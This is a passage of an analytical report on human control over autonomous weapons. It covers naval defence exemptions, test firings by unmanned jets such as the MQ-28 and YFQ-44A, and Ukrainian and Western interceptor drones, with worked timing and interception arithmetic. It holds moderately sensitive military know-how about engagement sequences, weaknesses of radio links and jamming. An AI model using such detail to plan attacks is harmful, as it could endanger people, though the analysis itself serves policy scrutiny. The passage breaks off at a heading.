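The point about short duration is also weaker than it looks, because each engagement lasts only a few seconds but the weapon may be ready to fire for much longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two friendly or civilian aircraft come within range every hour and that one pass in 10,000 wrongly meets the criteria. If the crew use automatic mode for ten hours, 20 aircraft pass and the chance of at least one mistaken engagement is 0.2%. If they leave it on for 60 days, 2,880 pass and the chance rises to 25%, unless an operator intervenes.

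The danger also depends on the weapon's range. An airliner cruising at 10,000 metres is far above Phalanx's range, so the gun mainly threatens helicopters, friendly jets and aircraft near an airport. Aegis missiles can reach that airliner from more than 100 km away. An exemption for "defensive" weapons would treat the two alike, although Aegis missiles can endanger far more bystanders. The word "local" in the American directive reflects this difference, but the directive doesn't specify a distance.

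The ICRC's wider proposals deal with this better than its list of targets does. In a legal position paper, the ICRC (2026) also called for limits on duration and area, for effective supervision, and for using autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Under that last condition, a destroyer could use automatic mode in an empty ocean but perhaps not beneath an airline route, even though a captain in the Persian Gulf might want it most there. A workable exemption would probably have to depend on the weapon's range and the traffic around it, and end when the crew no longer know what is flying nearby.

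### Rules and practice

Official rules are good evidence of which choices a government considers serious enough to refer to senior officials. The exemptions in Directive 3000.09, for instance, show that the Pentagon regards automatic defence of a ship as routine. Practice aboard ship may differ from the rules, and some researchers argue that supervision can satisfy a rule and still be nominal.

Outsiders cannot tell how often the Pentagon has used its main safeguard, the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. When asked in January 2023 whether any had, a defence official declined to discuss individual systems. Developers may have avoided autonomous designs, which would mean that the rule restrains them. They may also have used the exemptions, which would mean that the rule rarely affects them, or gone through reviews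 that stayed secret.

Captain Galluch was willing to spend months in the Gulf without active Aegis doctrine, which suggests that crews can also be more cautious than the directive requires.

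## What test firings from unmanned jets show

Between November 2025 and November 2026, four types of unmanned jet fired air-to-air missiles in tests: Turkey's Kizilelma, Australia's MQ-28, and the American YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A. The last three are collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), built to be directed by an operator in a crewed aircraft or on the ground. Directive 3000.09 classifies such a jet by whether the operator or the aircraft selects the target, so the most useful detail of each test is what the operator and the aircraft each did before the missile was launched.

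### Earlier shots by remotely piloted drones

Drones first fired at aircraft more than 20 years ago, while crews on the ground flew them by remote control. In 2002 the US Air Force fitted some of its propeller-driven Predators with Stingers, small heat-seeking missiles that soldiers usually fire from the shoulder, to defend the drones against Iraqi fighters. The work took 91 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (2009). On 23 December 2002 an Iraqi MiG-25 attacked one of these Predators over a no-fly zone. CBS News' *Iraqi Jet, U.S. Spy-Plane Dogfight*, which drew on video from the Predator's camera, reported that the MiG fired first and the Predator fired back. The Stinger fell short, and the Iraqi missile destroyed the Predator.

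The larger MQ-9 Reaper did better against a target that could not shoot back. In November 2017 an MQ-9 hit a manoeuvring drone with a heat-seeking missile, as a wing commander revealed ten months later in *MQ-9 Gets First Air-to-Air Kill in Training Exercise* (Pawlyk, 2018). In a 2020 exercise, another MQ-9 fired at a drone that stood in for a cruise missile. The crew used data from other sensors to know where to look, then found the drone, tracked it and manoeuvred into position, according to Bray in *ABMS Onramp 2 sees second MQ-9 AIM-9X shot*. In October 2024 an MQ-9 seems to have fired at an unidentified object off Yemen, with no visible effect.

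These crews flew the aircraft and fired the missile themselves. In the newer jets, a computer flies the aircraft and can carry out the launch, so the operator has much less to do.

### Two hits on real targets

| Aircraft and date | Target | Who tracked it | Who authorised the shot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma, November 2025 | Jet-powered drone | Kizilelma's own radar, according to its maker | Not disclosed | Hit |
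| MQ-28, 8 December 2025 | Jet-powered drone | Crew of an F/A-18F fighter | Operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft | Target destroyed |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Digital | Nobody: the software received a ready-made track | Human operator | Nothing to hit |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Digital | Not clear | Human operator, under Air Force policy | Nothing to hit |

Kizilelma fired its missile off Sinop, on Turkey's Black Sea coast. Its maker, Baykar, and the defence publisher Janes date the shot to 29 November, while the defence website TWZ dates it to the 28th. According to Baykar's press release *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025), the jet's own Murad radar detected and tracked a fast target drone, and Kizilelma then fired a Turkish radar-guided missile called Gökdoğan. According to Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile*, the missile has a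 range of more than 65 km and can find the target with its own radar, with or without corrections during the flight. Footage from a camera on the target drone shows the missile arriving almost head-on, so there is little doubt that it hit.

The operator's role is much less certain. Five F-16s took part, and the air force commander and Baykar's chairman watched from their cockpits. TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* pointed out that an F-16 could have found the target and passed it to the drone, and that the drone's operators could have been in the F-16s, on the ground or both. Baykar's account of the radar makes it less likely that an F-16 supplied the target, but the company did not say who gave permission to fire.

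Baykar described Kizilelma as using the missile "independently", according to Turkish Minute (2025). That could mean the aircraft's software made the decision to fire, or only that the aircraft did not need another aircraft's radar. The second reading is far more likely for a first test with generals flying alongside, but the published evidence doesn't rule out the other.

Baykar also called Kizilelma the first and only platform to have shown it can fight in the air. European Security & Defence (2025) corrected this by citing the MQ-9's hit in 2017. Baykar's narrower claim, that no unmanned fighter had previously destroyed a jet-powered target with a missile of this range, holds up better. Such claims go out of date quickly, and companies sometimes keep making them anyway. *Akinci UAV shoots down aerial target with Eren missile* (Binnie) reports that when Akinci, a propeller-driven Baykar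 drone, later shot down a target with a missile from the Turkish firm Roketsan, Roketsan called it the first air-to-air interception by an armed drone.

Australia's test is much better documented. An unmanned MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail took off from separate places and met over the Woomera range in South Australia. The E-7A is a large radar aircraft with operators at consoles in the cabin. In the account by Boeing (2025), which makes the MQ-28, one of these operators took charge of the MQ-28. The F/A-18F identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position, received permission from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120 missile, which destroyed the target.

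Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of Australia's air force, gave reporters a matching account. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* noted that neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the MQ-28 could have found and tracked the target by itself. Photographs from the trial show no infrared sensor on the aircraft's nose, although at least two other MQ-28s have carried one, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

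Boeing called the MQ-28's test firing an "autonomous weapon engagement" and said that it showed "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities", though by its own account people in one aircraft found the target and a person in another authorised the attack. "Autonomous" is fair for the flying, since nobody steered the MQ-28 with a stick, but misleading for the engagement. A reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that the aircraft had decided to fire.

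As in most test firings, the team had launched the target themselves, so the E-7A operator had almost nothing to identify. The test showed that an operator in one aircraft could authorize another aircraft to fire and hit a target, but not how well an operator would judge a track whose identity was in doubt.

Two hits are also too few to establish how reliable these aircraft are. If each missile had only an even chance of hitting, both tests would still succeed a quarter of the time. And air forces and manufacturers tend to publicise successful tests.

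The two programmes show how quickly a team can arm an unmanned jet. Kizilelma first flew with the Gökdoğan missile ten days before firing one. An officer told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that the Australian team went from the idea of a missile shot to the shot itself in nine months.

### What a digital target tests

The two American jets fired real missiles at simulated aircraft. Anduril's YFQ-44A fired first, over the Mojave Desert, and the Air Force announced the test on 15 July 2026. An Anduril vice president said in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) that the aircraft took off, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired an AIM-120 "as instructed". An Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever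 CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that the missile was inert. It left the aircraft under its own power, so "inert" presumably means that it had a working motor but no explosive warhead.

General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November with a shot over the China Lake range, in the same desert (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). It too fired at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The missile came from a bay inside the aircraft. A bay helps hide the aircraft from radar but makes the launch harder, because the doors must open and the missile must drop clear before it flies away.

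A digital target is a computer-generated track of an imaginary aircraft. Software calculates the aircraft's position, speed and heading from moment to moment and supplies them as a radar would for a real one. Testers can make the target as fast or as evasive as they like, repeat the same attack exactly and avoid the cost of a target drone.

| Part of the attack | Digital target | Target drone |
|---|---|---|
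| The operator's order reaches the aircraft | Tested | Tested |
| The missile leaves the aircraft safely | Tested | Tested |
| The aircraft passes target data to the missile | Tested | Tested |
| A sensor finds and follows the target | Not tested | Tested |
| The missile's own radar finds the target | Not tested, or only simulated | Tested |
| The missile hits | Not tested | Tested |
| Someone tells an enemy from a friend | Not tested | Hardly tested |

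The missing parts matter most when the target manoeuvres. Suppose an unmanned jet fires at an aircraft 60 km away that is flying towards it at 250 metres a second, and the missile averages 1,000 metres a second (these numbers are invented but plausible). The missile would take 48 seconds to reach the aircraft. If the aircraft turns by 30 degrees just after the launch, it will be about 6 km from the expected meeting point by then, so the missile needs corrections in flight. With a digital target, the computer receives the new course immediately and without error. A real radar might detect the turn late, or lose the target because of jamming. The digital test therefore shows whether corrections can reach the missile, but not whether a sensor would have supplied the right ones.

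General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, emphasised that the missile in the first test not only left the aircraft but "was tracking the target", according to TechRadar's *USAF's Autonomous AI fighter drone just fired a 'real' AMRAAM air-to-air missile*. The target was imaginary and reflected no radar waves, so the missile must have been following data that the aircraft sent or an echo that a computer simulated. Either would test the missile's steering, but the AIM-120's radar had no real aircraft to find.

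Ten days before its live shot, Baykar had Kizilelma lock its radar on to a crewed F-16 and fire a simulated missile, which the company counted as a direct hit in *HISTORIC TRIAL FOR BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA* (2025). This tested the radar against a real fighter, which a digital target cannot do, but did not test the launch or the missile's flight. In the live shot, Kizilelma fired a real missile at a real target, a drone. As of early December 2026, the US Air Force has not announced such a shot by either of its unmanned jets.

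### An AI-flown interception without a weapon

The Air Force tested the missing part, finding and following a real aircraft, on a different jet, the X-62A, which is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. In tests that ended in April 2026, an AI agent used an infrared sensor under the aircraft to find a T-38, a crewed training jet, and steered the X-62A to intercept it. The agent completed 27 interceptions in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The X-62A carried no weapon for these tests, and no account that the Air Force has published describes a simulated decision to shoot.

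The 2026 tests were new because the AI locked on to the target by itself, relying on what an infrared sensor detected. In the X-62A's earlier mock dogfights with a crewed F-16, human operators locked on to the target and the AI did the flying. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* explained that the two aircraft also exchanged data throughout those dogfights, so the AI did not have to work out where its opponent was. An enemy aircraft would not send the AI its position.

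These interceptions are better evidence about reliability than a single missile shot, though the published accounts give only the number completed, not the number attempted. Even if none of the attempts failed, a system that fails one time in ten would complete 27 attempts without a failure about 6% of the time. The target was also a single known aircraft over a test base, and an infrared sensor cannot receive an IFF reply, so following a T-38 does not show that the AI can tell a hostile jet from a friendly one.

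The X-62A is also a crewed aircraft. It has two seats, and a photograph in DefenseScoop (2026) shows a researcher and a squadron commander leaving for one of the missions. People in the cockpit can take over if the software does something dangerous, whereas the operator of a YFQ-44A can do so only by radio.

### What the operator, the aircraft and the missile each do

The MQ-28 and YFQ-44A tests divided the work between operator and aircraft in much the same way. The operator sets the limits within which the aircraft may act, picks a target and authorises the attack. The aircraft flies itself to where the missile can reach the target. It then runs the launch steps, which include passing the target's position and speed to the missile, checking that the shot is within range and releasing the missile. Once the missile is close enough, it uses its own radar to guide itself to the target.

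The Air Force is working on software that keeps an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, such as a boundary it may not cross or a minimum distance from other aircraft. The X-62A team tested such safety rules alongside the interceptions, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The rules can keep an aircraft out of neutral airspace, but they can't ensure that a target inside the boundary is the right one.

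The quality of the operator's decision depends partly on when they make it. In the example above, the unmanned jet fired from 60 km. Suppose the operator authorises the attack when the two aircraft are still 120 km apart and closing at 500 metres a second. The jet takes two minutes to get into range, and the missile then flies for 48 seconds. If a friendly fighter crosses between them during those two minutes, or the target turns out to be neutral, the operator can cancel the attack as long as the radio link still works, but cancelling may be impossible after the launch.

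An operator who waits until the jet is ready to fire can decide using information that is two minutes fresher. Boeing listed the steps in that order, with the MQ-28 moving into position before the E-7A gave permission. But waiting means the link has to work when the jet is closest to the enemy, where jamming is most likely. Anduril said the operator gave the order and the aircraft then fired, but it didn't give a time for either step or say what the aircraft would do if it lost contact in between. If the aircraft carried on, it would be acting on old permission, but if it held its fire, an enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link.

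### Two statements in one press release

The U.S. Air Force's July 2026 announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, seems to contradict itself. The Air Force pledges that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons", but General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says the tests confirm that these aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

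The two statements are compatible if the first is about the decision to fire and the second is about the steps that follow. This reading fits the Air Force's added statement that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. It also fits Anduril's account, in which the operator picked the target and ordered the attack, and the aircraft carried out the remaining steps.

But White's sentence also covers a kind of attack that the pledge forbids. Suppose a pilot tells the aircraft, "Attack anything that enters this area without answering IFF." The limits are "pilot-defined" and the aircraft carries out the sequence autonomously, but the pilot has approved a rule, much as an Aegis captain does with Auto-Special. The aircraft selects the target, possibly one the pilot has never seen. If the pilot instead says, "Attack track 12 if it comes within 60 km," the pilot has chosen the target,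 and the distance only determines when the aircraft fires.

The two statements are therefore compatible only if the pilot's parameters identify a particular target. The test firing doesn't show whether the aircraft would accept the broader instruction, because the operator didn't give it one. As with Taranis, the step that keeps a person in the loop may be a fairly small part of the software.

According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Air Force stressed that human operators will have to make any decision to fire. TWZ described the policy more loosely in August, writing that the Air Force sees people "at least being on the loop for the foreseeable future", especially to authorise lethal attacks. It expected the arrangements to change as operators come to trust the aircraft. Authorising each attack would put people in the loop rather than just on it. The Air Force's own wording is stricter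 and should count for more, but it describes a policy that a later chief of staff could change without altering the aircraft.

According to the release, the operator will also keep command of the aircraft "at all times". That was easy to arrange in empty airspace over a desert. In a war, it would depend on a radio link that the enemy would be trying to break, and the policy will matter most when the link is down.

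### From tests to production

The US Air Force ordered both jets into production in June 2026, before either had fired a missile. It asked for $996.5 million to buy Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) in fiscal 2027 and $1.37 billion for research and development, according to Air Force Times. Rogoway (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the Air Force plans to buy at least 500 of the first generation by 2032 and hopes to have the first in service by 2030. Before then, the aircraft will need many more tests, particularly against real targets.

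Pilots who direct these jets may also have a harder job than the operators in the tests. The US Air Force intends pilots of the F-22, a single-seat fighter, to be the first to direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) from the air. In Australia's test, an operator in the cabin of an E-7A supervised one MQ-28 and did not have to fly anything. An F-22 pilot would have to judge each request to fire while flying the fighter and watching for threats. Australia's defence industry minister said after the test that the country wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. If three aircraft each asked to attack a different target within the same 30 seconds, the pilot would have an average of ten seconds to judge each request.

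Britain is several years behind. The Ministry of Defence unveiled StormFighter, its programme for an uncrewed fighter, at a conference of air and space chiefs in July 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Will Storm Fighter suffer the same fate as Mosquito?*). The government has set aside an initial £300 million for it. In 2022 the ministry cancelled Mosquito, an earlier British project for an uncrewed companion to crewed fighters.

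BAE Systems presented its candidate, Brontanax, at the Farnborough air show on 22 July. Young (2026) reported in *UK’s BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with ‘Brontanax’* that the company has spent hundreds of millions of pounds of its own money on the aircraft and has a fully assembled one at its factory in Warton. Like Taranis, Brontanax is about the size of a Hawk trainer. BAE aims for 70 to 80% of a crewed fighter's capabilities at less than a quarter of the cost, or perhaps $25 million each.

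Unlike Taranis, Brontanax is a product BAE hopes to sell. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain would adopt it as a demonstrator and fly it in 2027. According to Aviation Week's *Brontanax Is Leading UK RAF Toward Autonomous Air Combat*, it should give the Royal Air Force its first operational experience with this kind of aircraft. BAE thinks it could enter service by 2030, which would leave about three years after the first flight to add missiles, test them and work out what a pilot must approve.

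## What trials and use of interceptor drones show

An uncrewed fighter like Brontanax may cost $25 million. The Ukrainian company MaXon Systems builds an interceptor drone, a much simpler uncrewed aircraft that attacks other aircraft, for roughly $3,500, according to DroneXL (2026). Its main target is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed, propeller-driven attack drone that flies to a programmed point and explodes. Russia builds its own versions, called Geran.

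Price is the main reason for building interceptor drones. Simkins (2026), in *X-Bow out to tackle cost quandary with sub-$100,000 drone interceptor*, compares a $4 million Patriot missile with the $35,000 Shahed it destroys, a ratio of 114 to one. For the price of one Shahed, the defender could buy ten of MaXon's interceptors. But an army that buys thousands of interceptors also needs a way to direct their flights.

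### From radar cue to collision

A ground radar finds the attack drone and measures its position, speed and course. A computer then predicts where the interceptor can meet it. If the attack drone flies straight at the launcher from a distance *D* at speed *v*, and the interceptor flies at speed *s*, they meet after *D* / (*v* + *s*) seconds. The interceptor flies to the meeting point on autopilot while the radar sends corrections. Once the interceptor is close, its own camera or small radar finds the target, and software steers it for the last seconds until it rams the attack drone or explodes beside it.

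Suppose a Shahed is 10 km away and approaching at 50 metres a second, and an interceptor takes off at once and flies towards it at 80 metres a second. They close at 130 metres a second and meet after 77 seconds, 6.2 km from the launcher. If the camera locks on at 200 metres, the software steers the interceptor for the last 1.5 seconds.

The operator can choose the target before launch. For about 75 seconds after launch, the operator can check whether a friendly aircraft is in the area and, if the radio link works, call the interceptor off. Some designs also send back a picture and wait for the operator to confirm the target. In others, a pilot steers the interceptor all the way. In the final 1.5 seconds, a person doesn't have time to recognise and correct a mistake.

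The operator can also delay the launch, but each second of delay brings the meeting point about 31 metres closer. The table compares the Shahed with a jet-powered drone assumed to fly at 150 metres a second.

| Attacker first seen at 10 km | Propeller drone, 50 m/s | Jet drone, 150 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor's flight time if it launches at once | 77 s | 43 s |
| Distance from the launcher where they meet | 6.2 km | 3.5 km |
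| Longest wait that still allows a meeting 2 km out | 135 s | 28 s |
| Time to close the last 200 m | 1.5 s | 0.9 s |

An operator facing one Shahed has more than two minutes to approve the launch of an interceptor drone, whereas a sailor with Phalanx in manual mode may have 1.2 seconds. The need for speed is the best argument for automatic ships' guns, but it is a weak argument for automatic interceptor drones unless the attacking drone has a jet engine or many drones arrive together.

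Real drones also turn, and if the Shahed changes course by 20 degrees halfway through the flight, it will be about 650 metres from the predicted meeting point. The interceptor then needs fresh radar data or a camera that can search a wide area.

An interceptor may also miss. If it ends up 600 metres behind a Shahed, it gains on it at only 30 metres a second and needs another 20 seconds to catch it. It can never catch the jet. The Ukrainian firm Yartura advertises a faster interceptor, the Dancer 4.5.0, which reaches 450 km/h (125 metres a second) and turns to attack again by itself, according to sUAS News' *Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor* (2026). A second attack adds the risk that the software will mistake another drone nearby for the original target.

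### What Ukrainian operators do

Pilots still fly most Ukrainian interceptors by hand, Brett Velicovich, president of the American manufacturer Powerus, told Terrill (2026, *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors*). The pilot watches video from the interceptor's camera and steers the interceptor into the target. This keeps a person in control until impact but occupies a trained pilot for the whole flight.

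MaXon's system takes its targets from Ukraine's radar network, UNITED24 Media reported. The operator watches them on a screen, selects one and orders the attack. The software then plans the route, flies the interceptor to the target, recognises the enemy drone's outline and steers into it, according to *ШI-перехоплення* (Богапов, 2026). Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) gives a top speed of 300 km/h, close to the 80 metres a second in the example, and a working radius of 30 km. The interceptor can navigate without GPS.

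The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* puts the automated share of the interception at 95%. The figure is hard to interpret because the remaining 5% includes choosing the target and ordering the attack. The operator approves a radar track before the camera shows what the object looks like, and software then identifies the object from the camera image. This is a useful second check if the software rejects a light aircraft that the operator chose by mistake. But the software could also lock on to the wrong object, and neither the company nor the ministry has published how often it does.

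MaXon seems to have put the approval at a different point in the sequence at first. In February, Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (2026) listed the steps as launch, target selection and "engagement confirmation". As with an unmanned jet, a later decision can use newer information but depends more on the radio link.

The operator of LITAVR, an interceptor drone from the Ukrainian company F-Drones, confirms the attack near the end of the flight. After the operator clicks "Start", the drone takes off, catches up with the target and locks on. A few hundred metres from the target, it slows down and follows it until the operator clicks "Intercept". РБК-Україна's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів (відео)* describes LITAVR both as fully autonomous and as having a human in the loop. Both descriptions are true if "autonomous"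 refers to the flying. F-Drones claims a range of 65 km and said in July that combat trials were still to come.

### What Ukraine's figures count

Interceptor drones work. General Oleksandr Syrskyi reported that they destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% from February to March. Neither source gives the number of sorties in May, so their figures don't show how often an interceptor hits.

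The total includes several types of drone. sUAS News puts the number of Russian aerial targets destroyed that month at nearly 57,400, including just over 5,000 Shaheds. Interceptors thus accounted for about 6% of everything shot down, but probably for a much larger share of the long-range drones. The figures also don't separate interceptors flown by hand from those guided by software. If Velicovich is right that most were flown by hand, May's total is mainly evidence of what skilled pilots can do.

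Russia responded with jet-powered drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi count about 350 launches in June and 1,500 in July. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine stopped about 55% of the 2,730 launched in September. By 6 December, Ukraine was stopping at least 80%, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, quoted in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026).

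That improvement cannot be credited to interceptor drones alone. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters down 40% of all jet-powered drones. He may have meant 40% of those launched, which would be half of the drones stopped, or 40% of those shot down, which would leave 60% to other defences. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) counts 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds among the month's interceptions. It credits the overall result to aircraft, missile units, mobile gun teams, drone operators and jamming.

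Official figures also differ for the older drones. Drapatyi said Ukraine stops 95 to 100% of them, depending on the weather, but *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reported a General Staff figure of 91% for one week in late November. Vivdych's outlet counted 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others that got through that week. All these numbers come from the Ukrainian military, even when journalists analyse them. They are good evidence of a trend but weaker evidence of how well any one weapon works.

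### American, Israeli and British designs

The three best-known American interceptors differ mainly in how much a launch costs. Raytheon's Coyote resembles a small missile. A rocket booster launches it from a tube, a jet engine powers its flight, and it explodes near its target. Each one costs around $100,000. The US Army has used it against drones in the Middle East.

**Roadrunner**, from Anduril, takes off vertically on two small jet engines and can land again if it isn't needed. An operator can launch it at a doubtful track, look more closely and bring it back, so launching it is a much less serious decision than firing a missile.

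**Merops** comes from a company backed by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google. Its propeller-driven interceptor, Surveyor, costs about $15,000. A crew can fly it with a game controller or let it find the target with its own sensor. Press reports in late 2025 credited it with downing more than 1,000 Russian drones in Ukraine. Poland and Romania were receiving it at the time, so the officials who quoted its record often had an interest in its adoption.

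Israel's **Iron Drone Raider**, from Airobotics, catches small drones in a net and lowers them by parachute. The net reduces the danger to people below, and a friendly drone caught by mistake may survive.

The British company BAE has tried a reusable drone that launches rockets instead of ramming its target. *BAE brings multi-shot laser-precision missiles to quadcopter interceptors* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the company's T-150, a large quadcopter, carried three laser-guided rockets in a counter-drone test at an American air base. These rockets home on the reflection of a laser that a person or machine must keep pointed at the target. Switching the laser off in time would probably make the rocket miss, so an operator might be able to stop the attack even after firing. In 2025, Britain agreed to manufacture Octopus, an interceptor that Ukrainians had designed.

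| Interceptor | Range | Guidance near the target | Operator's role | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote | About 10–15 km | Own seeker | Orders the launch | Combat use, according to the US Army; no success rate |
| Roadrunner | Not published | Own seeker | Directs it; can recall it | Mostly the maker's tests |
| Merops | No reliable figure | Own sensor or a pilot | Flies it or supervises | Over 1,000 drones, according to press reports |
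| Iron Drone Raider | A few kilometres | Camera and software | Supervises; approval not clear | Mostly the maker's demonstrations |
| T-150 with rockets | Not clear | Reflected laser light | Not clear | One US test, reported by Szondy |
| MaXon | 30 km | Camera and software | Selects the target, orders the attack | Successful combat test, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| LITAVR | Up to 65 km | Automatic lock-on | Orders the launch, then the strike | Maker's field trials, reported by РБК-Україна |

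The evidence is best for the simplest designs, because crews in Ukraine have used them in the largest numbers. There is much less evidence about the features that replace an operator.

### Guardian 3 and "fully autonomous"

Powerus presented Guardian 3 on 12 October 2026 as a fully autonomous interceptor. A pilot flies the earlier Guardian 1 by hand. Guardian 2 launches in the direction of a drone that a radar has detected, but Velicovich told Terrill that "you still have to do that final phase of manual kill". He said that Guardian 3 launches towards a threat on a cue from the radar, and that software then finds and strikes it.

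Velicovich told Peter Felstead that in the last 200 metres the interceptor's cameras lock on to the target, and the interceptor gets in front of it or chases it (Felstead (2026), in *AUSA 2026*). Guardians fly at 349 km/h, or 97 metres a second. Against a Shahed, the last 200 metres take 1.4 seconds head-on and 4.3 seconds from behind.

Velicovich added that "we also have the capability to turn back manually". That could mean recalling the interceptor or returning it to a pilot's control. Either would help during most of the flight, which can cover 15 km, but not in the last 1.4 seconds.

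Velicovich doesn't mention anyone approving the launch or the strike in either interview, though someone may. He explained the design by saying that the armed forces of the United States, Europe and the Middle East lack Ukraine's drone pilots, so by "autonomous" he may mainly mean that nobody has to fly the drone. A customer could still require a soldier to authorise each launch, which would put that soldier in the loop. If the radar's cue is enough to launch the drone, the soldier is on the loop at best, and only while the radio link works.

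LITAVR has the same label as Guardian 3, but the two seem to behave differently if the operator does nothing. LITAVR keeps following its target without striking, while Guardian 3, as Velicovich describes it, would strike.

The published results give little information about Guardian 3. Powerus claims that 89% of launches end in an interception, but that figure covers both manual and semi-autonomous launches, and Felstead doesn't report how many launches it is based on. According to the company's website, a radar seeker is entering service while the visual and laser seekers are still being tested. The camera lock-on that Velicovich described may therefore not be ready.

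There is military evidence for the earlier models. SOFX's *Air Force Special Warfare Tests Kinetic Drone Interceptor in Counter-UAS Exercise* (2026) reported that US Air Force special warfare airmen brought down a drone with Guardian 1 at a range in Arizona on 7 April 2026. Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force tests commercial drone killer in Arizona* (2026) reported that the target stood in for a Shahed. In a press release that month, Powerus (2026) announced a limited Air Force order for Guardian 2. The order shows interest from a customer but is weak evidence of performance in combat.

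### The case for automatic launch

MaXon believes manual interception does not scale, and the arithmetic supports this. If 40 Shaheds arrive at ten-second intervals and each interception takes 77 seconds, up to eight interceptors will be in the air at once, so manual control needs eight pilots. If software flies the interceptors and an operator needs ten seconds to choose each target and order the attack, one person can just keep up.

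Automating the flying therefore saves most of the human work. Automatic launch saves only the last ten seconds of it per target, and a second operator would double the time available for each decision. The pilot shortage that Velicovich describes strongly supports using software to steer, but gives much less reason to let software decide what to attack. Automatic launch becomes more attractive when several jet drones arrive at once, or when a small unit has to guard a base all night for weeks. Powerus sells a container for this purpose that can sit unattended on a perimeter for weeks, then open and launch interceptors by itself.

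Jamming is a separate problem, because a pilot needs a working video link until impact. MaXon's operator seems to need the link only until the order to attack, but LITAVR's operator needs it near the target, where an enemy may be jamming. The Swedish K100XR avoids the problem by finding and attacking its target without outside control, which lets it keep radio silence, according to InternetUA's *У Швеції створили дрон-перехоплювач, який здатен самостійно виявляти та знищувати цілі* (2026). But an interceptor that receives no signals cannot be ordered to stop. The K100XR resembles a fire-and-forget missile if a soldier picks the target before launch. If it picks its own target in flight, the operator is out of the loop and the drone probably falls outside the American exemption for supervised weapons, though its three-kilometre range limits what it can reach.

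### Other aircraft in the same sky

A light aeroplane can fly at the same speed and height as a Shahed. The US military puts the Shahed in Group 3, which covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg). For two decades that was also the US weight limit for light-sport aeroplanes, which can carry two people. A rule that selects targets by speed, height and size could therefore select either aircraft.

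Ukraine has less of this problem than most countries because it closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022. Its crews still have to avoid their own fighters, reconnaissance drones and the propeller-driven aircraft from which some Ukrainians shoot at Shaheds. In the Gulf, airliners and private aircraft fly in the same airspace as the drones, so success over Ukraine is weak evidence that automatic launch would be safe in the Gulf.

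Velicovich suggested that an air force could place Guardians around a base in the Gulf to "cover anything coming in", which at an air base would include its own aircraft. An aircraft on a normal landing approach is only about 800 metres up when it is 15 km from the runway, the limit of Guardian's range. IFF can protect aircraft with a working military transponder, but many small drones don't carry one.

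A camera can help if it has a clear view and its software can tell a Shahed from a light aeroplane. Cloud and darkness make that harder, and a small radar seeker gives an operator no recognisable picture to check. The base's crew could instead close a block of airspace or allow automatic launch only during an attack, but they would also have to keep track of their own interceptors. Ukraine's new jet-powered Alexa Spatium flies home if it misses, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine unleashes a turbojet interceptor built to chase Russian attack drones*. Like an attacking drone, a returning Spatium is small, fast and heading for the base.

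## What combat at sea since 2023 shows

Like a base that launches interceptor drones automatically, warships in the Red Sea have had to avoid hitting friendly aircraft. In October 2023 the Houthis, an armed group that controls part of Yemen and gets weapons from Iran, began missile and drone attacks that soon spread to merchant shipping. American and British destroyers shot down many of these weapons while cargo ships and friendly jets were nearby. In 2024, US Navy leaders told the Associated Press that the fighting was the Navy's most intense running sea battle since the Second World War.

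### The Navy's totals

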